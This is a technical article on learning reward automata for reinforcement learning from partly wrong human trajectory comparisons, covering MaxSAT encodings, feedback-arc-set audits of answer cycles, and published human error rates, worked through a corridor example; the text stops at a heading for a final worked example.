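# Learning reward automata from partly wrong trajectory comparisons with MaxSAT

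## Comparison answers, reward automata and why one wrong answer matters

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, but writing the reward function by hand is awkward when the value of a behaviour depends on the order of events in it. Instead, one can show a person pairs of trajectories (records of what the agent did from start to finish) and ask which is better. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, cite earlier work suggesting that people are better at comparing than at giving exact scores. A program can then search for a reward automaton that orders the trajectories in agreement with the answers. A reward automaton is a small machine with finitely many states that gives every trajectory a rank or a total reward.

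People also make mistakes. They misread a recording, press the wrong key or lose track of what they were judging. An exact search for an automaton has to fit every answer, including the mistakes, so it either fails at the right size or returns a machine that is larger than it should be. MaxSAT, a form of logical constraint solving that allows some constraints to be violated for a penalty, can avoid this because the solver may discard a few answers. No published system appears to combine all the parts of this method. Work on learning automata from preferences assumes consistent answers, while work on learning automata from noisy data starts from labelled strings or traces. A practitioner has to assemble the method, and some of the steps that connect its parts have to be derived from published results.

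### From trajectories to event words

A raw trajectory is a long list of positions and actions, most of them irrelevant to the person, so the first step is to reduce it to events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) do this in *Reward Machines* with a labelling function, which takes one step of the trajectory (the old state, the action, the new state) and returns the set of high-level events that are true after that step. Their running example is an office on a grid, where an agent can pick up coffee, collect mail, reach an office or break a decoration by stepping on it.

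*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a short trajectory in the same office. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks down two cells to the office. The labels are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. Removing the empty labels leaves the event word "coffee, office". An event word is a finite sequence of symbols, one for each relevant event, and is the automaton's only input.

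That reduction can go wrong before any solver runs. Parac and colleagues require the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Suppose the person dislikes slow routes and no event records time. The person may then strictly prefer one of two trajectories that have the same event word. No automaton over those words can satisfy this comparison, because it would have to rank a word above itself. The answer therefore has the same effect as a wrong one, even though the person made no mistake.

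A comparison answer is a recorded statement that one event word is preferred to another, or that the two are equally good. It is a wrong answer, or mislabeled comparison, if it differs from what the person's true preference implies.

### Two ways for an automaton to order words

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of event symbols, an initial state q0 and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It starts in q0 and follows one transition per symbol until the word ends. The textbook version divides the states into accepting and rejecting ones. A reward automaton instead attaches values, commonly in one of two places.

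An automaton can assign the values to its states. Each state q has a rank λ(q), and a word has the rank of the state it ends in. One word is better than another if its rank is higher, and two words are equally good if their ranks are equal. An automaton with k states can distinguish at most k ranks.

A reward machine assigns values to its transitions. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the simple form as a finite-state machine that outputs a number at each step, based on its current state and the events that have just occurred. In the coffee task, the machine stays in its first state until the agent gets coffee, then moves to a second state, and outputs a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. Breaking a decoration ends the episode without reward. The value of a whole word is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

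Ranks on states can be converted to rewards on transitions when there is no discounting, but the reverse is not always possible. To convert ranks, each transition from q to q′ gets the reward λ(q′) − λ(q). The intermediate terms cancel, so the total for a word is λ(final state) − λ(q0), which gives the same order as the ranks with the same number of states. In the other direction, a machine with a single state that gives a reward of 1 for every event orders words by length, which no finite set of final-state ranks can do. Anyone setting up the learning problem therefore has to choose a form first, because the smallest automaton that fits a set of answers can depend on the form.

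### The corridor example

A robot starts at its charger, at one end of a corridor, and crosses the corridor n times. Each crossing is one event, a, so the run is the word a^n. The person prefers runs that end at the charger, which means even n, and cares about nothing else. The example is invented, small enough to check by hand, and its data are six answers:

1. a^2 over a^1
2. a^4 over a^3
3. a^2 over a^3
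4. a^4 over a^1
5. a^6 over a^5
6. a^5 over a^4

Answer (6) is wrong: after five crossings the robot stands at the far end, and after four it is at the charger.

The true automaton has two states, "at the charger" and "at the far end". The first has the higher rank, and each crossing moves the automaton from one state to the other. It agrees with answers (1) to (5) and violates (6), so its discard count, the number of answers it violates, is 1. Fitting all six answers, including the wrong one, exactly with final-state ranks takes six states instead of two.

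The answers put a^6 over a^5, a^5 over a^4 and a^4 over a^3, and the words a^1 and a^2 fit in without a contradiction, so all six words can be put in a single ranking. The problem appears only when a small automaton has to produce that ranking.

The extra states also produce wrong rankings beyond the six answers. In one of the six-state automata that fit, the sixth crossing leads back to the state of a^2, so the automaton then cycles through four states. It ranks a^5 over a^4, to match the wrong answer, and because of the loop it also ranks a^9 over a^8, a^13 over a^12 and so on indefinitely. The person never gave these further answers and would disagree with all of them.

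With summed rewards, the same data need only four states. Rewards of 0, 1 and −1 on the first three crossings, and 1 on every later crossing, give totals of 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for a^1 to a^6, which satisfy all six answers. The two-state machine for the true preference gives a reward of −1 for leaving the charger and 1 for coming back. The six-state figure applies to final-state ranks, which the example uses from here on.

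### SAT, MaxSAT and the search for the smallest automaton

*Revisiting SAT-Based Solvers* (Alòs, Ansótegui and Torres, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals joined by "or". SAT is the problem of finding values for the variables that make every clause in a list true, or showing that no such values exist. In MaxSAT each clause has a weight. A solution must satisfy every hard clause, which has infinite weight, but may violate soft clauses, which have finite weights. The task is to satisfy all the hard clauses while minimizing the total weight of the violated soft clauses. A core is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together.

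*MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) gives a small MaxSAT example. The hard clauses are "x1 or x2" and "not x2 or x3"; the soft clauses, of equal weight, are "not x1" and "not x3". The soft clauses can't both be satisfied, because if x1 is false, the first hard clause forces x2 to be true, and the second then forces x3 to be true. Setting x1 true and the other two variables false violates only "not x1", which gives the minimum violated weight of 1.

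Exact learners use plain SAT. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) look for the smallest reward machine that reproduces a set of traces, where each trace pairs a sequence of labels with the sequence of rewards the agent received. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they write a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states reproduces every trace. The search stops at the first k that works, and the solution specifies the machine. They choose the smallest machine on the principle of Occam's razor, and their convergence proof depends on that choice.

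The same loop works for comparisons if the formula requires ranks that agree with the answers. On the corridor data, it finds no automaton for k from 1 to 5 and stops at k = 6. A practitioner who knows that two states should be enough, and runs only k = 2, learns that no two-state automaton agrees with all the answers. Answers (5) and (6) form a core at k = 2, because a^6, a^5 and a^4 need three different ranks and two states provide only two. The core doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong.

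MaxSAT finds an automaton that minimizes the total weight of discarded answers, instead of only checking whether one fits them all. The rules that make the machine a deterministic automaton stay as hard constraints, while each answer gets a relaxation variable that can switch its constraints off. At k = 2 and with equal weights, the optimal solution discards answer (6) and keeps the other five.

### Preference automata and the cost of finding a small one

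Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the noiseless version of the problem. Their preference automaton is a deterministic finite automaton with a rank on every state and a partial order on the ranks. Because the order is partial, a word may be better than another, worse, equally good or incomparable. An answer in their data can likewise record a strict preference, a tie or incomparability. The corridor automaton is a simple case with two ranks, one above the other.

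Deciding whether some preference automaton with at most k states agrees with a given set of answers is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can check a candidate automaton by running both words of each answer through it and comparing the ranks, which takes time proportional to the total length of the words. The proof that it is NP-hard is a reduction from a problem that E. Mark Gold showed to be hard in 1978, which is to decide whether some ordinary automaton with at most k states accepts all of a given set of positive strings and rejects all of a given set of negative ones.

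The reduction turns labelled strings into comparisons. Rahmani and Fu treat any two strings with the same label as tied, and every positive string as strictly better than every negative one. If an ordinary automaton separates the strings, giving its accepting states a high rank and its other states a low rank produces a preference automaton that agrees with all the comparisons. Conversely, if a preference automaton agrees with the comparisons, all the positive strings must end in states of one rank and all the negative strings in states of another. Making the states with the first rank accepting then gives an ordinary automaton that separates the strings. Neither step changes the number of states. An efficient method for learning preference automata would therefore solve Gold's problem efficiently, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

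The argument also works without ties. If the data contain only strict answers, a positive and a negative string cannot end in the same state, because they would then have equal rank when one must rank higher than the other. If the accepting states are exactly those where positive strings end, the automaton therefore separates the two sets. So the problem is just as hard for data without ties, such as the corridor answers.

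Rahmani and Fu learn by merging states, which avoids the hard search. Their algorithm first groups the words that tie answers connect, directly or through a chain, and makes each group a rank. It then uses the strict answers to order the ranks. Next it builds a prefix tree, with one node for each distinct prefix of the words in the data, and tries to merge each node with earlier ones, starting from the shortest prefixes. If a merge leaves a state with two different successors for the same symbol, the algorithm merges those successors too and continues down the tree. If this brings two different ranks together, it rejects the original merge.

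The algorithm provably recovers the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time whenever the sample is characteristic. Such a sample has prefixes that exercise every transition of the true automaton, a word that ends in each state, and, for each pair of states, a comparison that tells them apart. The answers must also determine, directly or by transitivity, how every two words in the sample relate.

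In the main experiment, a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor ranks runs highest if they begin with tulips and go on to another flower, and lowest if they pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids rank in between, and are incomparable with each other. Rahmani and Fu drew ten samples of random words at each sample size, and compared each word with either a third or half of the words in its sample. The table shows how many of the ten samples allowed the algorithm to recover the true automaton.

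| Words in the sample | Each compared with a third | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Comparing each word with more of the others helped more reliably than adding words. When each word was compared with a third of the sample and the sample had at least 300 words, the samples that were not characteristic violated only the last condition, because their answers left the relation between some pair of words unsettled. One person could not supply nearly as many answers as these samples need. Comparing each of 200 words with half of the rest takes at least about 10,000 different pairs. The true automaton generated all the answers, so none was wrong. A person who erred once in a hundred comparisons would give about a hundred wrong answers in a sample of that size.

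The algorithm cannot handle wrong answers. Rahmani and Fu define the learning problem for a sample that comes from an unknown preference automaton, so by definition the sample contains no wrong answers. A single wrong tie between a good word and a bad one merges their groups into one rank, and every strict answer between the groups then conflicts with the merge. A wrong strict answer can create a cycle among the ranks, so the relation between them is no longer a partial order.

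State merging forms ranks from ties, and none of the six answers in the corridor data is a tie. Each of the words a^1 to a^6 therefore gets its own rank, and the algorithm cannot merge any two of them. It can merge only the empty word, which no answer mentions, and it merges that word with a^6. The result is a ring of six states, and removing answer (6) beforehand gives the same ring. A SAT search that chooses the ranks itself finds the two-state automaton from the five correct answers. When people mostly give strict answers, state merging is a poor substitute for the solver even without noise.

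### REMAP and the consistent teacher

Hsiung and colleagues let the learner choose the comparisons. Their algorithm, REMAP, adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 method for learning an automaton by questioning a teacher. In L*, the learner asks for the values of words and records the replies in a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Rows with the same entries become one state. From time to time the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a word for which the automaton gives the wrong value.

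REMAP fills its table with variables because a comparison does not give the value of either word. Each answer adds a constraint, such as "the value of the first word exceeds the value of the second", and a tie merges the two variables. Once the table defines a complete set of states and transitions, a constraint solver picks values that satisfy every constraint. The resulting machine has its outputs on the states, like the final-state ranks above. Unlike Rahmani and Fu, Hsiung and colleagues assume that any two words are comparable.

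REMAP provably finds the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has n states and v possible output values, REMAP proposes at most n + v − 1 candidates, and the number of comparisons grows polynomially with n and with the length of the longest counterexample. In tests on 14 tasks from two grid worlds, one of them the office, the version that checks each proposal exactly always found the correct automaton. A second version tests proposals on random words, and its chance of finding the correct automaton approached 1 as the number of test words grew. The exact version needed about 0.21 · N · ln N comparisons for N different words in the table, or roughly 1,500 for a thousand words.

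REMAP sorts words to reduce the number of comparisons, so one wrong answer can put other pairs in the wrong order too. When the teacher prefers a word to some reference word, the learner places that word above everything already known to lie below the reference, and never requests those comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues' guarantee that the solver finds values holds only if the teacher's preferences are consistent. In the corridor with two permitted output values, a teacher who once wrongly puts a^5 over a^4, and correctly puts a^4 over a^3, has required three different values, so the solver has no solution. With more values permitted, the constraints may stay satisfiable, and the table can then acquire states that the true automaton lacks.

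In the setting that Hsiung and colleagues analyse, the teacher also has to give the correct value of the word with each counterexample, as well as compare runs. This is easy for a program that holds the true machine, but much harder for a person who can only say which of two runs looks better. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work.

Learners that do tolerate errors handle errors from sources other than comparisons. Parac and colleagues assume that the sensors are unreliable, so the agent may believe it has picked up coffee when it has not. Their method, Prob-IRM, gives each trace a penalty and searches for a reward machine that minimises the total penalty of the unexplained traces plus a term for the machine's complexity. A trace with an infinite penalty must be explained, just as a hard clause must be satisfied. But each trace has its own label, which records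 whether it reached the goal, hit a dead end or did neither. A comparison answer relates the ranks of two words without fixing either rank, so their encoding cannot be applied to wrong comparisons without changes.

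## Checking the answers for contradictions before solving

Some wrong answers directly contradict other answers, and a practitioner can find these conflicts quickly before building an automaton. The check also gives the minimum total weight of answers that any automaton, however large, must violate.

The check uses an answer graph with one node for each distinct event word and one arc for each strict answer. Each arc points from the preferred word to the other and carries the answer's weight.

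Opposite answers to the same pair put an arc in each direction between two words. In a longer preference cycle, the person prefers u to v, v to w and w to u. A strict answer between two trajectories with the same event word gives an arc from a node to itself. No automaton of any size can satisfy all the answers in any of these cases, because the rank would have to fall at every arc and still return to its starting value. Other answers conflict only because the automaton has too few states, as (5) and (6) do in the corridor at two states. The graph does not show these conflicts.

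To find the cycles, a program divides the graph into strongly connected components, which are groups of words in which every word can be reached from every other by following arcs. An answer lies on a cycle exactly when both its words are in the same component. Standard algorithms find the components in time proportional to the number of words plus the number of answers. Rahmani and Fu define characteristic samples using the full list of relations that the answers imply. Computing that list takes time proportional to the cube of the number of words, but the audit does not need it.

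Opposite answers about the same pair of words should both stay in the data. Suppose someone preferred u three times and v twice. An automaton that ranks u higher violates two of these answers, while one that ranks the words equally violates all five, a difference of three. Replacing the five answers with one net answer for u would shrink that difference to one.

### The least possible discard weight

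A feedback arc set is a set of arcs whose removal leaves the graph without cycles. The minimum weighted feedback arc set is the one with the smallest total weight. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026) gives an example with two cycles, 1→2→4→1 and 2→3→2. The cycles share a node but no arc, so breaking both requires removing at least two arcs, and removing 4→1 and 3→2 is enough.

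The weight of this set in the answer graph is a lower bound on the total weight of the answers that must be discarded. No published work on preference automata appears to state this result, but it follows from the definitions in two steps.

Some automaton reaches the floor. After removing a minimum feedback arc set, we can list the words so that every remaining arc points from an earlier word to a later one, and give earlier words higher ranks. We then turn the prefix tree into an automaton with one state for each prefix, where the missing transitions can lead anywhere. Each word ends in its own state, which can carry that word's rank, so the automaton satisfies all the remaining answers.

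Second, no automaton can discard less weight than the minimum feedback arc set. The rank falls along every arc whose answer the automaton satisfies, so those arcs cannot form a cycle. The arcs of the violated answers are therefore a feedback arc set. Limiting the number of states or ranks can raise the discarded weight but not lower it. The same lower bound applies to summed rewards, because a word's total must also fall along every satisfied arc.

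When all weights are 1, the same lower bound applies to the number of wrong answers. Correct answers agree with the person's true ranking, so they contain no cycle, and the wrong answers therefore form a feedback arc set.

In the corridor data, the arcs run from a^6 to a^5, from a^5 to a^4, from a^4 to a^3 and a^1, and from a^2 to a^1 and a^3. They form no cycle, so the floor is 0 and the audit does not detect that answer (6) is wrong. A cycle was unlikely anyway, because only the four answers among a^1, a^2, a^3 and a^4 form a ring. If all six answers were random, that ring would be a cycle in 2 of 16 cases, so the floor would still be 0 seven times out of eight.

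*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) applies a general version of this comparison to choices made by language models. It compares the size of the feedback arc set with the sizes for 50 graphs with the same links but random directions. A person's floor suggests careful answers only if it is well below the random ones. This test requires some redundant questions, but REMAP skips every comparison that earlier answers already imply, so its data contain almost nothing for the audit to check.

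Now suppose the person gives a seventh answer, a^3 over a^6, which is wrong because the robot ends at the far end after three crossings and at the charger after six. This answer closes a cycle of four: a^6 over a^5, a^5 over a^4, a^4 over a^3, and a^3 over a^6. Discarding any one of them breaks the cycle, so the floor is 1, although two answers are wrong and the true automaton violates both.

The popular shortcut of counting circular triads, which are cycles of three items, would miss this cycle. M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith tested judges this way in a 1940 paper, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites. If the judge has compared every pair, any longer cycle implies a circular triad. In the corridor data, no three words have all three of their pairs compared, so there is no triad to count.

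Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, but MaxSAT can solve each component separately. For strict answers, a component needs one variable for each pair of words, to record which comes first, and two hard clauses for each triple, to rule out its two circular orders. Each answer is a soft clause. A component of 100 words has 4,950 variables and 323,400 hard clauses.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) uses a faster heuristic, which arranges the nodes in a row and removes every arc that points left. This always breaks the cycles, but the removed arcs may weigh more than necessary, so their total weight is not a valid lower bound. If all answers have equal weight, the number of cycles found that share no answers is a valid lower bound, because a different answer must be discarded from each.

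Deleting the minimum feedback arc set can remove correct answers, as two of the four equally good deletions do in the corridor. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) applied a greedy version of this deletion to comparisons by AI judges, and found that 50–70% of the removed arcs were random errors. That is well above the 20–30% expected from removing arcs at random, but the other 30–50% were not random errors. It is better to ask the questions in a cycle again and pass any answers still in conflict to the solver, where the structure of the automaton can help decide between them.

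### Answers that declare a tie

An "equally good" answer becomes two arcs, one in each direction, each meaning "at least as good as". A cycle made only of ties is harmless, so a cycle is forbidden only if it contains at least one strict arc. *Recognizing when a preference system is close to admitting a master list* (2022) applies this rule to preference lists that may come from one common ranking. The floor is the minimum total weight of arcs that must be removed to break every forbidden cycle, and finding it is called the subset feedback arc set problem. Each arc of a tie can carry the tie's full weight, because a minimum solution never removes both. Two forbidden cycles that used the tie in opposite directions would join into a forbidden cycle without it.

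Rahmani and Fu merge tied words into one group, which treats every tie as certain. If people can be wrong about ties, merging first may make the lower bound on wrong answers too high, because only strict answers can then be removed.

Ties can expose errors that strict answers alone would not. If the corridor user also says, correctly, that a^4 and a^6 are equally good, the answers form a forbidden cycle in which a^6 beats a^5, a^5 beats a^4, and a^4 equals a^6. The floor then rises from 0 to 1, and the wrong answer (6) is among three answers to ask about again. The interface should therefore offer "equally good" as a choice, because otherwise any answer the person gives about a^4 and a^6 will be wrong.

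### How often people give wrong answers

Asking the same person the same question twice separates error from differences in taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with pairs of chatbot responses. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). If a person errs independently with probability e each time, the two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68% agreement corresponds to an e of 20%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and some participants may have changed their answers to "about the same".

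Ratings vary in a similar way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In another, they differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of 281 cases where two prompts had the same meaning but different wording. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

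Different people disagree at comparable rates, though some of that disagreement reflects taste. In *MSBench* (2026), three annotators all agreed on 63.3% of 30 pairs of generated videos, and one annotator's choice matched another's in 77.0% of 74 cases without ties. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work that found about 25% disagreement among human labelers.

Researchers usually check comparisons of robot trajectories against the reward function that came with the task. *CLARIFY* (2025) had people compare 1.5-second clips of a simulated walking robot and tested two ways of choosing the pairs, with three runs of 100 labels for each. The labels agreed with the task's reward 87.08% of the time when the method chose clearly different clips, and 66.67% when it chose clips on which its reward models disagreed. The conditions were favourable, since the labelers were the researchers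 themselves and could skip unclear pairs.

A person can disagree with a task's reward without being wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons in two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen. Random answers would contradict it about half the time, so the people were probably judging by something other than the reward. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) also cite earlier evidence that human and scripted labels often disagree. They filtered their own crowdsourced labels twice, so an unfiltered set may well be worse than published ones.

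Based on these figures, a practitioner should expect roughly one in eight to one in three answers to be wrong. Comparing short event words under a clear rule may be easier than judging how well a robot walks, but nobody seems to have measured the error rate for such comparisons, so a pilot can be used to measure it. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats a fixed set of 20 of its 1,800 robot scenarios for every participant to distinguish stable personal preferences from noise. Repeating comparisons this way in the pilot can also help set the clause weights later.

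Cycles are much rarer than errors. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants had no cycles in any group of budget comparisons. No one appears to have published a cycle rate for human comparisons of trajectories. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates from 4.7% to 15.3% for AI judges on long answers to questions.

Suppose three words have a true order and each pairwise comparison is wrong independently with probability e. The chance of a cycle is e(1 − e), which is 16% at an error rate of 20%, while the chance of at least one error is 49%. About two thirds of the triples that contain an error are therefore still consistent. A single error creates a cycle only if it reverses the comparison between the best and worst words, since reversing a comparison between neighbours produces a different but consistent ranking.

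### Which answers go wrong

The best evidence suggests that errors cluster on close pairs. In *CLARIFY*, labels became more accurate as the difference in total reward between the clips grew. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 34 of 46 choices they had called "much better" but only 17 of 29 they had called "slightly better", although samples this small leave the gap uncertain. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI judges, with most of their cycles in a few documents whose competing summaries differed only slightly in quality. The noise model in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a higher error rate for similar trajectories. Clustering weakens the audit, because mistakes between neighbours in the ranking are the least likely to create a cycle.

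There is less evidence on tiredness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift many of one person's labels together, but it proposes a way to audit for this and does not measure how often it happens. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, suspect fatigue in one follow-up experiment, where people trained to judge by a particular criterion failed to apply it in a new setting. Recording the time and order of the answers takes little effort and lets a practitioner check whether repeat agreement drops late in a session. It is also hard to screen out unreliable people in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of the inconsistency in their data.

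Annotators who misread the instructions in the same way make the same errors. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that the rate of non-conflicting comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75 when annotators were told to look for omissions and concentrate on major mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that people may compare trajectory clips by adding up the rewards or by judging how good the decisions were, and that these criteria can favour different clips. Training people and, in some settings, rewording the question shifted their answers towards the intended criterion. If the task involves no chance, showing complete runs from the same start avoids this ambiguity, because the run with the better decisions also has the higher total reward.

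The audit can miss an error shared by all the answers. If the corridor user wrongly thinks runs should end at the far end, every answer is reversed. The graph still has no cycle, and a two-state automaton with its ranks swapped fits perfectly, so MaxSAT would discard no answers. A few questions with obvious answers would catch the mistake.

### Wrong answers and wrongly detected events

A person can answer correctly about a trajectory whose event word is wrong. Suppose the robot crosses the corridor four times and the detector misses one crossing, so the run enters the data as a^3. The person rightly prefers this run to one with three crossings and to one with five. The data then contain "a^3 over a^3", which no automaton can satisfy, and "a^3 over a^5", which contradicts the true automaton because it ranks both words equally.

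Discarding these answers removes the immediate conflict but does not correct the word. Each further comparison with that run can add another wrong answer, and discarding each one adds a separate penalty. If there are enough of them, adding states to fit the faulty word incurs a lower penalty than discarding them all. A penalty on the whole trace, as in Parac and colleagues' Prob-IRM, suits this fault better than a penalty on each comparison.

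The practitioner should store the identifiers of the two trajectories with each answer, as well as their event words. If the same trajectory keeps appearing in answers that form cycles, the practitioner should replay its recording and check its events before asking the person again.

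## Encoding the automaton so that each answer can be discarded

After the audit, the remaining answers go into one logical formula for a fixed number of states k. The formula describes a deterministic automaton, assigns ranks to its states and to the compared words, and states each answer in a form that the solver can discard for a penalty. The encoding of the automaton is published and well tested, but published encodings of the rest cover only simpler data, such as words labelled good or bad. The rank and answer clauses below extend those encodings to strict comparisons over several ranks, and no published system appears to use these clauses in this form.

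### The automaton clauses

*Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* (Heule and Verwer) starts from the prefix tree and assigns each node to one of k states. If two nodes share a state, the automaton treats the same continuation identically after either one. The variable x(v,i) is true if node v is in state i, and y(l,i,j) is true if reading symbol l in state i leads to state j. In the clauses, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", p is the parent of node v, and l is the symbol on the branch from p to v.

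| Clause | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x(v,1) ∨ … ∨ x(v,k) | every node v | Every node is in some state |
| ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(v,j) | every node v, i < j | No node is in two states |
| ¬x(p,i) ∨ ¬x(v,j) ∨ y(l,i,j) | every node v except the root, all i and j | A parent in i and a child in j fix the transition |
| ¬y(l,i,j) ∨ ¬x(p,i) ∨ x(v,j) | every node v except the root, all i and j | The transition and the parent's state fix the child's state |
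| ¬y(l,i,j) ∨ ¬y(l,i,h) | every symbol l and state i, j < h | A transition has at most one target, so the automaton is deterministic |
| y(l,i,1) ∨ … ∨ y(l,i,k) | every symbol l and state i | A transition has at least one target, so the automaton is complete |

One more clause, x(root,1), makes state 1 the initial state.

Three of these groups are logically redundant: the ban on a node being in two states, the rule that fixes the child's state, and the completeness rule. Removing them doesn't change whether the formula has a solution, but keeping them can help the solver. In Heule and Verwer's earlier tests, in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, redundant clauses made the formula about four times larger, but that version was still the fastest on the hardest problems. The earlier paper also gives the determinism rule backwards in one place, where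 merging two nodes forces their parents to merge. The later paper has the correct rule, that merging the parents forces the children to merge, so it is safer to copy.

Heule and Verwer's tests also included redundant clauses that force two nodes into different states if merging them would put an accepted string and a rejected string in the same state. These clauses are valid only if the labels are correct, so a learner from unreliable answers must leave them out. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, drop them when labels may be wrong. The learner must also leave out clauses that force two words into different states because someone preferred one of them.

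The Python library *dfa_identify*, documented on Ecosyste.ms, builds the encodings of Heule and Verwer and of Ulyantsev and colleagues from lists of accepted and rejected words. A practitioner could keep its automaton clauses and replace the clauses for labels instead of programming the automaton part from scratch.

### Ranks for states and words

Heule and Verwer's labels need one further variable for each state, z(i), which is true if state i accepts. With R ranks, numbered from 1 (worst) to R (best), each state needs R − 1 variables instead. Let s(i,r) be true if state i has rank at least r, for r from 2 to R. If there are four ranks, a state of rank 3 has s(i,2) and s(i,3) true and s(i,4) false. A hard clause rules out gaps:

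- ¬s(i,r+1) ∨ s(i,r), for every state i and every r from 2 to R − 1.

This is called an order encoding. Ulyantsev and colleagues use one for a different purpose, to keep a list of suspect labels sorted. With two ranks, s(i,2) has the same role as z(i).

Setting R equal to k excludes no ranking of the states, because k states can have at most k different ranks. A smaller R is an extra assumption about the person's preference, and if R is too small, the solver has to discard correct answers.

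The answers concern words, so the formula must carry the ranks from the states to the tree nodes where compared words end. Let t(v,r) be true if the word ending at node v has rank at least r. For every such node, every state i and every r from 2 to R, there are two hard clauses:

- ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬s(i,r) ∨ t(v,r)
- ¬x(v,i) ∨ s(i,r) ∨ ¬t(v,r)

Together they say that a word in state i reaches threshold r exactly when state i does.

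### Stating an answer and switching it off

The closest published comparison clauses come from Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*. They learn ordinary accept/reject automata from both labels and preferences. If the person prefers v to w, their encoding adds the clause ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(w,j) ∨ ¬z(j) ∨ z(i) for every pair of states i and j. This clause requires i to accept if v ends in i, w ends in j and j accepts.

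These clauses only prevent the automaton from accepting w while rejecting v. It can still accept both words or reject both, so a one-state automaton that accepts everything satisfies all of the clauses. Shah and colleagues use labels to exclude that automaton. A person who only compares trajectories gives no labels, so the clauses for a strict answer must exclude ties.

"v over w" is true if there is some threshold r that v reaches and w does not, so that t(v,r) is true and t(w,r) is false. A solver needs this condition as a list of clauses. An equivalent condition is that v always reaches the rank above the one w reaches, which takes R clauses:

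- t(v,2)
- ¬t(w,r) ∨ t(v,r+1), for every r from 2 to R − 1
- ¬t(w,R)

The word v cannot have the lowest rank, w cannot have the highest, and in between v stays at least one rank ahead.

Each answer m now has one relaxation variable b_m, which appears in every clause of that answer. The first clause, for example, becomes b_m ∨ t(v,2). If b_m is true, all the clauses of answer m are true whatever the ranks are, and the answer no longer constrains the automaton. These clauses are all hard, and a single soft clause, ¬b_m, penalizes discarding the answer by the answer's weight.

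If two words are equally good, they reach the same thresholds. For every r from 2 to R, a tie adds two hard clauses that share one relaxation variable:

- b_m ∨ ¬t(v,r) ∨ t(w,r)
- b_m ∨ t(v,r) ∨ ¬t(w,r)

In an optimal solution, the violated soft clauses have the same total weight as the answers that the automaton violates. If the automaton violates answer m, at least one of the answer's clauses is false without b_m, so b_m must be true and the answer's weight is added to the total. If the automaton satisfies the answer, b_m can be false, and an optimal solution makes it false if the answer's weight is positive. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for labelled traces. Its method learns formulas of linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the robot reaches the goal and never touches water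 before that", using one soft clause for each trace.

Without minimisation, for example under a fixed limit on discards, the solver may set b_m to true even for an answer that the automaton satisfies. Ulyantsev and colleagues' variable for a wrong label likewise permits a wrong label without requiring one. Running all the compared words through the returned automaton is therefore a safer way to compute the discard count than counting relaxation variables.

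A person may also say that two trajectories are incomparable, as in Rahmani and Fu's data, which ranks on a single scale cannot express. One alternative is to replace the ranks with variables d(i,j), true if state i is at least as good as state j. Hard clauses make this relation reflexive and transitive. If the two words end in states i and j, a strict answer favoring the first requires d(i,j) to be true and d(j,i) to be false, a tie requires both to be true, and incomparability requires both to be false. Like Shah and colleagues' clauses, these constraints refer to pairs of states, so each answer takes up to 2k² clauses.

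### Corridor answer 1 in full

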